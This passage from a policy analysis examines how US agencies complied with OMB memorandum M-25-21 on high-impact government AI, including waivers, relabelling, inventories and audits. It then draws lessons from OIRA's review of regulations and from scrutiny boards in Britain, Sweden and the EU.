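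Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights, health, safety or access to things such as housing, credit, jobs and government services. The definition also covers effects on critical infrastructure and valuable government assets. A system can qualify even if a person oversees it. OMB presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including patient diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, detecting fraud against government services and screening job applicants. To overcome the presumption, an official must explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use doesn't meet the definition.

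But the presumption, like the definition, applies only to AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision. An agency can argue that a person makes the decision and the software only informs it. If the chief AI officer accepts that argument, the system is exempt from the safeguards.

The memorandum also excludes national security systems and software that follows only human-written rules. Neither Robodebt nor the program Revenue NSW first used to empty bank accounts would have counted as AI.

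For each high-impact use, an agency must test the system before launch, write an impact assessment, monitor the results and train the operators. It must also provide suitable human oversight, give people a chance to appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. The impact assessment covers costs, data quality and effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer who did not help develop the system comments on it, and an official signs to accept the risk.

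Both the reviewer and the official work for the agency. Nobody outside the agency has to agree before the system goes live, so M-25-21 does not create an approval gate. Agencies must document their safeguards and be ready to report them to OMB. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency "must safely discontinue" it.

The Biden memorandum was stricter in some respects. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, notes that it required plain-language public notices and, for rights-impacting AI, ways for people to opt out. But OMB granted year-long extensions for 206 uses in 2024, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. M-25-21 has no extension procedure, so an agency that needed more time in 2026 had to stop using the system or find another way to keep using it.

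### Ways out of the requirements

The memorandum and the reporting rules leave an agency several ways to avoid documenting a full set of safeguards.

| Way out | Who decides | What the agency must do | What OMB learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The chief AI officer personally | Write a risk assessment for that system and recertify the waiver every year | The agency reports the waiver within 30 days |
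| Pilot | The chief AI officer | Keep the scale and duration limited, and apply safeguards where practicable | The inventory lists a pilot |
| Return to pre-deployment | The agency | Take the system out of use | The inventory shows the new stage |
| Not high-impact | An agency official | Explain the decision in writing if the use is on the presumed list | The inventory shows the new label, and OMB can ask for the explanation |

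A waiver is a formal decision that a required safeguard need not apply to a given system. To grant one, the chief AI officer must find that the safeguard would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". This wording probably changed little from the Biden rule, because FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* quotes the same test when it describes the 2024 policy, though Langevin considers the new rule more permissive. The exemption for pilots more clearly loosens the requirements, and the memorandum sets no maximum number of users or months for a pilot.

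Agencies have hardly used waivers. None of the roughly 20 compliance plans that FedScoop found in autumn 2025 confirmed one. This is a good sign if agencies were meeting the requirements in full, but a waiver is also the most laborious way to avoid them, and the most visible because the agency must publish a summary. An official who believes that software isn't a principal basis for a decision can avoid all the safeguards with one written explanation, while a waiver covers only the safeguards it names.

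The reporting rules add to this incentive. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to answer the inventory's questions about safeguards only for fully deployed, high-impact uses. An agency that changes a use's stage or removes its high-impact label no longer has to answer them.

### What agencies did at the deadline

Agencies publish inventories of their AI uses each year. OMB's consolidated version for 2025 has 3,611 entries, 445 of them high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of the high-impact entries. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a private tabulation of OMB's file, lists 114 at the Justice Department and 55 at Homeland Security. These three departments account for 86 per cent of the high-impact entries.

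Shortly after the deadline, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* gives the agencies' answers and compares them with the updated inventories.

| Agency | Change | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Paused or discontinued any use that fell short | Did not say which uses, or how many |
| Veterans Affairs | Answered the safeguard questions for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment | None reported |
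| NASA | Removed uses that fell short | No completed independent review for its one high-impact use |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot | No information on appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact | Some safeguards missing for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses | Did not comment |
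| General Services Administration | Ended no uses | Inventory has no risk levels |
| Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | No updated inventory | No public evidence of compliance |

Justice and Homeland Security together have 169 high-impact uses, 38 per cent of the total, so their lack of published information matters more than whether NASA finished one review. They may have met the requirements, but the public had no way to tell.

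The Department of Homeland Security missed the deadline after a partial government shutdown had limited its operations for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that the shutdown didn't justify missing a deadline the department had known about for a year. The department's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph someone and check the person's identity against a database.

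Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory months late, with safeguards deleted from some entries. Officials may have stopped applying those safeguards, or they may only have stopped reporting them. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) conclude in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

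### Systems that agencies switched off

The deadline probably stopped some uses of AI. Labor said it had paused or ended every use that didn't meet the standards, and Veterans Affairs took four high-impact uses out of service. Withdrawing even one hospital tool that hasn't been properly tested could prevent serious harm, such as a missed tumour.

The agencies have mostly not explained what the withdrawn systems did or why they withdrew them, so it is hard to tell how much harm the withdrawals prevented. The State Department told FedScoop that it had decommissioned none of its AI uses, although its inventory showed a retired high-impact pilot, which may simply have finished.

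The government-wide figures have the same problem. About 9 per cent of the entries in the consolidated inventory were retired, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. OMB's inventory fields don't include the reason for a retirement or its date. An agency might end a project because its contract expired or the staff who ran it left. Government Executive reports that the White House also ordered agencies to stop using software from the AI company Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon. That order could account for some retirements unrelated to safeguards.

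With retirement dates, a researcher could check whether agencies withdrew unusually many high-impact systems in March 2026 while retiring other systems at the normal rate. The four withdrawals at Veterans Affairs were about 4 per cent of its 94 deployed high-impact uses, which isn't obviously more than ordinary turnover.

### Fuller paperwork

The deadline most clearly affected disclosure. Veterans Affairs answered nine questions about safeguards for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including software that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams. Labor began publishing risk levels. The updates also exposed gaps, such as NASA's unfinished review. If NASA's system was fully deployed and had no waiver, M-25-21 required the agency to stop using it.

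Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses across government still lacked some of the required information. Brookings published that figure less than two weeks after the deadline, so it may not reflect every late update.

AI Analytics reports that 318 of the 445 high-impact entries have no answer about pre-deployment testing. Pilots and unlaunched systems did not have to answer, so this gap is less serious than it looks. For the other 127 entries, agencies reported that testing was established in 45 cases and in progress in 82. The 82 are more worrying because the question is compulsory only for deployed systems, so many of them were probably already in use before anyone had finished the testing that should have come first.

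The figures on appeals are weaker still. Only 16 entries list an established process for challenging a result, while 78 list one as in progress and 34 list it as not applicable. Some of those 34 may be reasonable, since software that removes personal details from documents doesn't need an appeals process. The 78 processes still in progress can't yet help someone whom an AI system has wrongly flagged.

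The agencies supplied all these answers themselves, and nobody outside the agencies has checked them against the running systems. More paperwork doesn't always provide more information. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs described its protections for veterans in more detail in its 2024 inventory than in its 2025 one.

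### Changing the label

The two uses that the Department of Energy relabelled were Copilot for Microsoft 365 and Copilot Studio at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Copilot is a general-purpose AI assistant, and Copilot Studio is a tool for building such assistants. If laboratory staff use them to draft emails and summarise reports, the original label was probably wrong, and requiring an appeals process would have made little sense.

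But a general-purpose assistant can do many tasks. An employee could use the same Copilot licence to summarise a colleague's disciplinary file. The risk depends on the task, so one label for the whole product will be too strict for most uses and too lenient for a few.

The Department of Energy also has the only active waiver that FedScoop identified. It excuses a search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. But the department lists that tool as not high-impact, and if that listing is correct, the tool didn't need a waiver.

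The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is harder to defend. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that only two of the department's nearly 450 entries are high-impact, compared with 59 per cent at Veterans Affairs and 36 per cent at Justice. Both high-impact entries describe systems in pre-deployment, so on paper HHS had nothing to fix by April. But according to one of them, a contractor began using the tool in 2024.

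A low share alone is not suspicious. NASA also has only one high-impact use among 425, and it explained that most of its AI is still in research. But HHS runs health programmes and looks after children who arrive in the country without a parent. In 2024 it put four uses in the riskier categories, and none of them is high-impact on the new list.

One of the four is a tool that extracts details about parents from the notices border officials send when they separate a child from a parent or guardian. HHS now argues that the tool only extracts data and is not a principal basis for decisions. That may be right if staff read the original notice. But HHS adopted the tool because staff had tracked this information inconsistently by hand, so some may come to rely on its output.

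Another of the four helped with a backlog of reports about the safety of children whom the department had released from its care. According to the 2024 entry, the AI would recommend which reports to prioritise. A very similar entry for 2025 mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. The inventory doesn't show whether HHS removed the ranking function or only rewrote the description. Removing the function would have reduced a real risk, because a bad ranking could delay attention to a child in danger, but a new description alone would leave the children no safer.

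The other two would help review applications connected with health service scholarships. For one, HHS plans to have AI read applicants' essays and "do the first cut at scoring". HHS did not even list either use as presumed high-impact.

Agencies across government have presumed 110 uses to be high-impact and then decided they were not. Brookings also matched more than 1,000 entries across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the uses that agencies had treated as risky in 2024, 175 (85 per cent) kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at Justice. Eight uses gained the label for the first time, including some in diagnosis and health care billing. Although agencies kept most labels, four times as many uses lost one as gained one. For more than half of the uses that lost the label, the agency's reason was that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision.

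### When a person reads the whole file

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, published guidance that encourages agencies to use this argument in hiring. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (OPM, 2026), written in consultation with OMB, concludes that AI used to support résumé screening is generally not high-impact, although OMB lists hiring among the uses it presumes to be high-impact. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that agencies had been "overly cautious".

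Under OPM's conditions, an official must review the applicant's whole file as well as the AI summary, and must be able to reach the same result from the source documents alone. If officials in practice accept whatever the software produces, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

These conditions are sensible, but they remove much of the reason for using the software. Suppose 300 people apply for a job, and an official needs 12 minutes to read each file and 2 minutes to read an AI summary of it.

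reading every file = 300 × 12 minutes = 60 hours

reading only the summaries = 300 × 2 minutes = 10 hours

An agency cannot save those 50 hours and still meet OPM's conditions. If it meets them, a summary with references may still help an official find the relevant page or notice a missed qualification, but it will save far less time. Agencies under pressure to hire faster will be tempted to claim the exemption and skip the reading.

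Staff cuts make full reading less likely. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes that assessment to an Agriculture Department technology official. If there aren't enough people to check the output, the software becomes the main basis for decisions, whatever the inventory shows.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Alder that the guidance was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions. But he objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates can strongly affect who gets a job without being subject to the safeguards. Friedler suggested to FedScoop that the test could simply be whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That would be easier to apply and harder to evade, but it would also cover many more harmless tools, so OMB would need lighter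 duties for low-risk ones.

### A fraud pilot that cost $300,000

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024, although federal rules required one. According to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, its first inventory appeared in March 2026 and listed seven uses of AI. SBA identified none of them as high-impact.

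In January 2026, the Small Business Administration (SBA) signed a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The pilot was not in the inventory. According to Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, SBA's inspector general believes the pilot meets the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) definition of high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent". OMB presumes that fraud detection in government services is high-impact. By July, SBA was expanding its work with Palantir.

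The pilot may have been small enough to qualify for the exemption, but the chief AI officer has to certify an exempt pilot. The inspector general found that SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board. SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations in September, nearly six months after the deadline.

The Internal Revenue Service has a similar gap on a larger scale. In the same month, Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the agency had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

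### Why OMB did not use the budget

Under M-25-21, agencies must summarise a high-impact system's costs and expected savings, chief AI officers advise on the funding needed to comply, and budget officials sit on the governance boards. But neither the memorandum nor the reporting instructions provide for cutting the budget of an agency that misses the deadline. There appears to be no public record of OMB withholding money over the deadline, though it could have done so quietly.

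OMB had the legal authority to do more. It could have required agencies to attach proof of compliance to their budget requests, as it once did with privacy assessments. The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 also lets OMB's director hold agencies accountable for their information technology by recommending a smaller budget or adjusting how the money is released. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits the executive branch's power to withhold money Congress has appropriated, so setting conditions before the budget goes to Congress would be safer for OMB than freezing funds afterwards.

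It could also have started with a smaller fund. OMB and the General Services Administration run the Technology Modernization Fund, which Brookings reports has paid for more than 60 projects at 34 agencies. They could require every applicant to show that its existing high-impact systems comply. Agencies choose to apply, so refusing them would not take away money that a programme already depends on.

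OMB's inventory has no field for cost, and some agencies leave out the identification numbers that would let a reader follow a system from one year to the next. A budget examiner who wanted to withhold money from a non-compliant system would therefore struggle to match its inventory entry to a budget line. Adding a cost field and making the identification numbers compulsory would be inexpensive.

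That would still miss AI that costs almost nothing. In 2025, companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed deals with the General Services Administration to offer agencies their models for $1 or less for a year, according to FedScoop.

OMB may also not have wanted to slow agencies down. In M-25-21, OMB told agencies to remove "bureaucratic bottlenecks", and its deputy director for management publicly welcomed the growth in AI use shown in the inventory. An office that both promotes AI use and polices it will find it awkward to punish an agency for adopting AI too quickly. The order against Anthropic shows that the White House is willing to make agencies stop using AI when it considers the reason important enough.

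### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined OMB's guidance in March 2026. For *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026), GAO asked 12 experts about the privacy risks of AI and the difficulties of managing them. It then selected ten difficulties that guidance could reasonably address and compared them with five OMB documents, including M-25-21.

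OMB's guidance fully addressed only two of the ten: the need for a more skilled workforce and the difficulty of expanding AI systems that protect privacy. It also did not specify which known privacy risks agencies should consider, such as the risk that a system reveals sensitive details from the data behind it. An agency could therefore complete an impact assessment under M-25-21, including a section on privacy, without considering that risk.

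GAO recommended that OMB fill these gaps by issuing new guidance or helping agencies share what works. That would improve the assessments agencies write, but it would not help with systems that agencies have decided are not high-impact. In its report, GAO did not test whether agencies had met the April deadline.

OMB provided no comments on the draft. It had also declined to meet the auditors for an earlier GAO review, *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025). That review followed up on 35 recommendations about federal AI that GAO made to 19 agencies in 2023. By July 2025, three agencies, including OMB, had implemented four of the recommendations, and the other 16 agencies had not yet implemented theirs. GAO can publish such findings and report them to Congress, but it cannot make an agency switch off a system. OMB has more power over agencies and already holds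 up their draft regulations until its own staff have reviewed them, but it has no equivalent check for AI.

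## What review of government regulations shows about central checks

The staff who hold up those draft regulations work in the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of about 50 people inside OMB. Since 1981 they have read agencies' important draft rules along with each agency's regulatory impact analysis, its written account of a rule's costs, benefits and alternatives. A budget office that reviewed AI systems would work in much the same way, with a small team reading an agency's own assessment against a deadline. Researchers have studied OIRA for longer than any other checkpoint of this kind.

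### How a rule gets through OIRA

In 1981 President Reagan ordered executive branch agencies to send all their rules to OIRA for review. President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993, which still governs the process, narrowed the review to "significant" rules. A rule is significant if its effects on the economy reach $100 million a year, or if it conflicts with another agency's work, alters a spending programme or raises novel legal or policy issues. The last criterion resembles the British Treasury's "novel, contentious" test.

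An agency sends a significant rule to OIRA before proposing it to the public and again before making it final. If the rule is "economically significant", which usually means it passes the $100 million mark, the agency must also quantify the costs and benefits of the rule and of reasonable alternatives where it can, and explain its choice.

OIRA normally has 90 days to review a rule, as McLaughlin and Ellig explain in *Does OIRA Review Improve the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis?* (2011). Its administrator can add 30 days, and the head of the agency can ask for more time. If OIRA and the agency can't agree, the administrator can return the rule with a written explanation of how it conflicts with the executive order. Administrators have sometimes let a rule go ahead but issued a public letter listing the faults in its analysis.

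The reviewers of AI systems in Canada and New South Wales have no comparable power over an ordinary high-risk system. But OIRA's power depends on the president's support, because courts can't enforce the executive orders. OIRA also has to check both that a rule's analysis is sound and that the rule fits the president's policies, and these two jobs conflict when the president wants a rule that has a poor analysis.

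Agencies proposed 14,795 rules between 2008 and 2013, and OIRA did not review 90.6 per cent of them (Ellig 2016, *Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis*). Many of the unreviewed rules were probably minor. Only 82 rules, or 0.6 per cent, had dollar estimates of both benefits and costs.

### Grading 130 analyses

Ellig's figures come from the Regulatory Report Card, a project of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. It covered the 130 economically significant "prescriptive" rules (rules that require or forbid something) that agencies proposed and OIRA cleared between 2008 and 2013. Two trained evaluators read each proposal and its analysis. They scored the agency from 0 to 5 on each of four criteria: how well it demonstrated the problem and traced its cause, and how well it analysed alternatives, benefits and costs. A 0 meant little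 or no relevant content, and a 5 meant a complete analysis with at least one example of best practice.

The average was 10.7 out of 20, and the best rule scored 18. Agencies did better on the parts that take less work.

| What the analysis should contain | Reasonably thorough | Little or nothing |
|---|---:|---:|
| The expense of complying with the rule | 56% | 1% |
| A named problem | 42% | 25% |
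| Evidence of the problem and its cause | 13% | 48% |
| A wide range of alternatives | 19% | 26% |
| Evidence that the rule will deliver its benefits | 22% | 20% |
| Who gets the benefits | 21% | 24% |
| Who bears the costs | 31% | 10% |
| Costs that arise when people change their behaviour | 12% | 42% |

The remaining analyses fell in between. The weak results on who bears the costs would be especially worrying for an AI system. A careful answer to that question could have identified the people Robodebt would wrongly bill.

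An analysis can also contain a precise figure that is badly wrong. One of Ellig's examples is an Agriculture Department rule on inspecting catfish plants. Only one salmonella outbreak in the previous 20 years might have come from catfish, but the department assumed that catfish carried salmonella as often as chicken did. It therefore predicted that inspections would prevent more illnesses than anyone had ever linked to catfish. Robodebt's income averaging was a similar mistake.

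Evaluators also scored how well agencies explained how they had used the analysis. For 22 per cent of the rules, the agency gave a reasonably thorough explanation of how some part of the analysis affected a major decision. Another 59 per cent scored from 0 to 2 out of 5. Ellig labels this whole group "no explanation", which is too harsh, because a 2 on the project's scale means "some relevant discussion". Many of those rules must have scored a 2 to produce the reported average of 2.3. In *David versus Godzilla*, Ellig and Williams (2019) then rounded the 59 per cent up to two-thirds.

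The evaluators could see only what agencies wrote. An agency might say it used an analysis when it hadn't, in order to please OIRA. It might also not mention an analysis that did influence it, because opponents can challenge an analysis in court if the agency relies on it. The 22 per cent figure therefore measures how often agencies explained their use of analysis, and the share of analyses that changed a decision could be higher or lower.

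OIRA had cleared all 130 rules, so the low scores show that its reviewers let weak analyses through. This sample cannot show how much weaker the analyses would have been without review, because it contains no unreviewed rules, no rules that OIRA stopped and no earlier drafts.

The Mercatus Center's leanings call for some caution. Its evaluators scored consistently with one another, but people who train together can share a bias. However, they took their criteria from the government's own instructions and judged whether each analysis was complete, not whether the rule was a good idea. GAO found similar gaps in a review of 57 rules from 2011 to 2013. Ellig and Williams report that 19 per cent of those rules did not discuss alternatives and 63 per cent did not calculate net benefits, even though GAO checked only whether these elements were present.

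### Rules that move money get less scrutiny

The Mercatus Center also scored 40 "budget" rules, which implement programmes that spend or collect federal money, but stopped after two years because most of the analyses were much worse than those for the other rules. McLaughlin and Ellig found that, for 2008, analyses of budget rules scored about 47 per cent lower than analyses of the other rules, and OIRA's reviews of budget rules were about 48 per cent shorter.

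OIRA reviews budget rules differently from other rules. Its reviewers concentrate on whether the agency has correctly estimated the effect on the federal budget. McLaughlin and Ellig believe agencies therefore feel free to do less analysis for these rules.

That finding should concern anyone who wants a finance ministry to review AI, since many of the systems that have hurt people decide who receives or owes public money. If reviewers ask mostly about the budget, as Australia's ministers did with Robodebt, agencies will write little about anything else.

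The evidence for this explanation is thin, however. It comes from one year, and budget rules may simply be harder to analyse. Congress also tended to set deadlines for these rules, and rules with deadlines had shorter reviews and worse analyses.

### Does a longer review produce a better analysis?

Ellig and Fike (2016), in *Regulatory Process, Regulatory Reform, and the Quality of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, looked for the conditions under which agencies produce good analyses. They scored the 71 prescriptive rules from 2008 to 2010 on a 40-point scale, using a longer list of criteria that also covered how open and readable each analysis was. The average score was about 24. They then recorded what the agency and OIRA had done before publication and estimated how each step was related to the score, holding the others constant.

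| Circumstance | Rules | Difference in score (out of 40) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Earlier public notice or request for information | 34 | +3.7 to +4.2 |
| Consultation with state, local or tribal governments | 12 | +3.8 to +3.9 |
| Advisory committee | 32 | +1.1 to +1.6 (uncertain) |
| Public meeting before the proposal | 23 | −4.2 to −4.8 |
| OIRA had only an acting head | 10 | −2.7 to −2.8 |

Longer reviews also went with better analyses, up to a point. In one of Ellig and Fike's models,

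extra points = 0.09 × days − 0.0004 × days²

The average review time of 62 days is associated with an improvement of about 4.0 points out of 40. Another 30 days would add less than one point, bringing the improvement to 4.9, and it peaks at about 112 days.

The formula can't establish that the reviewers caused the improvement because, as Ellig and Fike accept, a thorough analysis may take longer to read. They tried to test whether good analysis leads agencies to consult more, using legal deadlines and other outside constraints to predict which steps an agency would take. They found no evidence that it does, but they could not find a similar way to test the effect of OIRA's review time.

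The result for acting heads is weaker than it looks because all ten rules come from the first months of the Obama administration, when agencies were also getting used to new leaders. Ellig and Williams interpret the result as evidence that a reviewer needs political influence, which is still plausible.

The finding about early notice is more convincing because Ellig and Fike show how it works. The Department of Energy published a preliminary analysis of an efficiency standard for refrigerators that left out repair costs. Manufacturers pointed out that efficient models have more parts that can break and that are often more expensive. The department then collected repair data and added the cost. Welfare recipients could have corrected Robodebt in the same way if Australian officials had asked them before the budget.

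Public meetings may have been linked to lower scores because organised groups reached a deal there, which left the agency with little reason to do the analysis well. Or the agency may have discussed the arguments there and not written them down.

Reviewers also seem to go easier on their political allies. Earlier research that Ellig and Fike build on found that conservative agencies produced weaker analyses under President Bush, and liberal agencies did under President Obama. A White House that wants to speed up AI adoption might be similarly lenient with the agencies that adopt it fastest.

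Ellig and Fike cite a 2003 study in which Croley found that OIRA's reviews changed more rules than they left alone. But Hahn and Farrow, in separate studies, concluded that OIRA had done little to make rules more cost-effective overall. Both findings can be true because a review can change a rule without making it more cost-effective.

### Tax rules, in and out of review

A better test would compare the same agency's work with and without OIRA review, and American tax rules nearly allow that comparison. Starting in 1983, an agreement between OIRA and the Treasury exempted most tax rules from review. The two agencies made significant tax rules subject to review in 2018, ended that review in June 2023 and restored it in July 2025.

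In *Applying the Regulatory Report Card to Tax Regulations*, Dooling and Hickman (2025) describe a study of rules published between January 2016 and June 2023. They plan to score the analyses of these rules with a version of the Report Card adapted to tax. For example, an agency that is only clarifying what counts as income won't have to prove that a market has failed. No results appear to have been published yet.

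The study will not score how agencies used their analyses, so it could find that the analysis improved but not that tax rules did. Timing is also a difficulty, because Congress rewrote much of the tax code in late 2017, a few months before the reviews began, and the new provisions were harder to analyse because the tax authority had little data on them. Dooling spent ten years as an OIRA analyst, and Hickman worked there on putting the 2018 agreement into practice. In *A Study To Evaluate OIRA Review of Treasury Regulations*, an earlier description of the project, Hickman and Dooling say they tend to think OIRA's reviews have positive results.

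In *Tax Regulations* (2026), GAO examined the analyses of four economically significant tax rules from 2020 and 2021. These were probably among the best available, since Treasury officials had named them as the most relevant to choosing between designs. All four properly considered alternatives, but only one fully covered costs and benefits, only one estimated the effect on tax revenue, and none had the summary table that OMB recommends.

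One of the four rules concerned a tax break for investment in poor areas. Suppose an investor made $1 million on one property and lost $300,000 on another. Under the proposed rule she could have deferred tax on $700,000, but the final rule let her defer tax on the full $1 million. The Treasury had compared the two designs, so its analysis informed the decision. But the analysis did not examine whether the more generous version would bring more investment to poor areas, which was the purpose of the tax break.

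Treasury officials told GAO that they usually lack the data or models to quantify costs and benefits, and that their agreement with OIRA does not require them to estimate revenue. Treasury disagreed with four of GAO's six recommendations.

Supporters of the review also told GAO they had found that reviewed tax rules came with longer explanations than unreviewed ones. This is weak evidence of quality because OIRA reviews the significant rules, which would need longer explanations anyway. Officials also told GAO that they had been adding explanations because more taxpayers were suing.

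### Scrutiny boards in Britain, Sweden and the European Union

OIRA's reviewers work for the president whose policies they review. Britain, Sweden and the EU have separate boards that judge only the quality of the analysis.

Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee publishes ratings of impact assessments as "fit for purpose" or "not fit for purpose", but it can't stop a measure. In November 2024 it rated the assessments for the Employment Rights Bill not fit for purpose overall, and the bill still became law in December 2025. Ministers were entitled to go ahead because the committee had judged the evidence and not the policy. But Parliament knew from the rating that the evidence was weak, whereas the public had no such warning about Robodebt.

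The share of impact assessments that Sweden's Better Regulation Council found acceptable fell to 41 per cent in 2025. Agencies may have become careless, or the standard may have risen. Sweden introduced new requirements for impact assessments in May 2024, so at least part of the fall may come from agencies that had not yet adapted. The council's opinions are advisory, and a pass rate this low suggests that agencies are not very worried about getting a bad one.

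The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board has more leverage. The European Commission normally needs the board's positive opinion before it can adopt a major proposal, and officials whose draft fails must revise and resubmit it. The impact assessment for the EU's own AI Act failed after a hearing in December 2020 and passed in March 2021. After a second failure, a vice-president of the Commission can still put the proposal to the other commissioners, who may go ahead.

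The board scores drafts at both the first and second submission, so it can compare two versions of the same document. This is better evidence than the Report Card's, which covers only the final version. But officials revise their drafts to satisfy the board's comments, so the board is almost certain to give the second version higher marks. An independent evaluator who scored both versions without knowing which came first would provide a fairer test. Even then, the scores would not show whether officials had changed the policy or only the document.

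### Using the budget to enforce standards

Ellig and Williams argue that OIRA needs help from the budget side of OMB. They calculate that OIRA's staff fell from 97 in 1980 to about 53 in 2019, while the staff of the agencies it oversees grew from 115,000 to 192,000. By 2019, those agencies had roughly 3,600 employees for every OIRA employee.

The ratio exaggerates the problem, because OIRA reviews rules, not employees. Ellig's figures imply that it reviewed about 230 proposed rules a year between 2008 and 2013, or roughly five for each member of staff. Staff also had to read the final versions and do other work, so the load was heavy but not unreasonable. Federal agencies listed 445 high-impact uses of AI in 2025. An office of OIRA's size could review those in about two years at the same pace, if it could hire people who understood the systems.

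Under the proposal, OIRA would grade each impact analysis against a published checklist and post the grades online. It would send its recommendations to OMB's budget examiners, and more senior officials would decide whether to request less money from Congress for an agency with poor analyses. Agencies would also have to set measurable goals for their rules, and the president could recommend cuts to programmes that repeatedly missed those goals.

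There is a precedent for giving this work to budget officials, who reviewed regulations at OMB from 1970 to 1976, before OIRA existed. Jim Tozzi, who helped run those reviews, recalled that many reviewers already had experience with cost-benefit analysis, and that OMB's budget powers could be "brought to bear on the agencies". However, this is one participant's memory, and Ellig and Williams do not compare the quality of analysis before and after the budget officials lost this role.

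The Bush administration later tried to tie its budget recommendations to evidence on how well programmes were working, with less encouraging results. The congressional committees that decide on spending showed little interest, even though members of the president's own party chaired them. An agency has little reason to fear a poor rating if it expects Congress to restore its money.

A budget cut could also leave an agency with fewer economists for its next analysis. OMB could avoid this by withholding money only for the project in question until the agency had fixed the analysis. That would be easier with an AI system, for which the agency usually has to pay a contractor or a development team, than with a regulation, which costs the agency little once officials have written it.

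Publishing the grades might help a good deal even without a penalty. Congress and journalists would know which agencies to question, and OIRA would find it harder to pass a poor analysis from a political ally. But agencies would soon learn what earns points. If they get points for including a section on alternatives, they will write one whether or not they considered any.

### Delay, secrecy and lobbying

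Critics most often complain that OIRA delays rules. Brookings' *How OIRA should review Treasury tax regulations* argued that the 2018 agreement had delayed guidance on the new tax law and made each rule more expensive to complete, with little evidence that the rules were better. GAO's figures suggest the typical delay is modest. Between January 2017 and March 2026, OIRA took a median of 34 days to review proposed tax rules and 21 days to review final ones, though a few reviews took more than four months. It met its agreed deadline in more than half of 107 reviews.

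Those figures leave out some of the work. Treasury officials told GAO that they often brief OIRA before formally submitting a complicated rule, and they had no data on how long this takes. The briefings are sensible, but they mean that the most important changes may happen before the official record begins, and that outsiders will find it hard to tell whether OIRA objected to the analysis or to the politics. OIRA's written explanations are much more informative, but it has to provide one only when it returns a rule.

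Lobbying is a more serious concern. Croley, and later Haeder and Yackee, found that rules were more likely to change, or changed more, when interest groups had met OIRA's staff. The groups may have won concessions, asked for meetings about the rules that were most likely to change anyway, or brought useful facts, as the refrigerator manufacturers did for the Department of Energy. Even if the groups won no concessions, reviewers hear mostly from people who can afford to attend. A company that sells fraud-detection software can send a lobbyist to the budget office, but the people whose benefits the software might stop don't know about the meeting.

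Central control can also remove protections. Goodwin (2025), in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, criticises the Trump administration for exempting individual firms from rules. He works for the Center for Progressive Reform, which supports stronger regulation. One of his examples is a bill by Senator Ted Cruz that would let another White House office, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, exempt businesses from existing rules to help the AI industry. Goodwin argues that this invites political favours.

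Defenders reply that somebody has to supervise the agencies. An agency knows far more about its own plans than the president or Congress does, and its staff tend to see its mission as the most important. Ellig and Williams add that officials are often promoted for finishing regulations, whatever the regulations achieve. Presidents of both parties have kept the review for more than 40 years, which suggests that they find it useful for controlling agencies but doesn't show that it benefits the public.

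### From rules to AI systems

Agencies can keep an AI system from reviewers much more easily than a regulation. An agency generally has to publish a rule before the rule can take effect, so it can't easily avoid OIRA review unnoticed, but it can start using software without telling anyone. M-25-21 calls for agencies to list their AI, but the fraud pilot missing from the Small Business Administration's list shows how much the listing depends on the agency.

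The document OIRA reviews also includes the full text of the rule, which is what will bind people. A reviewer of an AI impact assessment reads only a description of the software. The software may differ from that description at launch, and it may change whenever the agency retrains the model or the supplier updates it. The reviewer would need test results from the system itself and the right to see it again after major changes.

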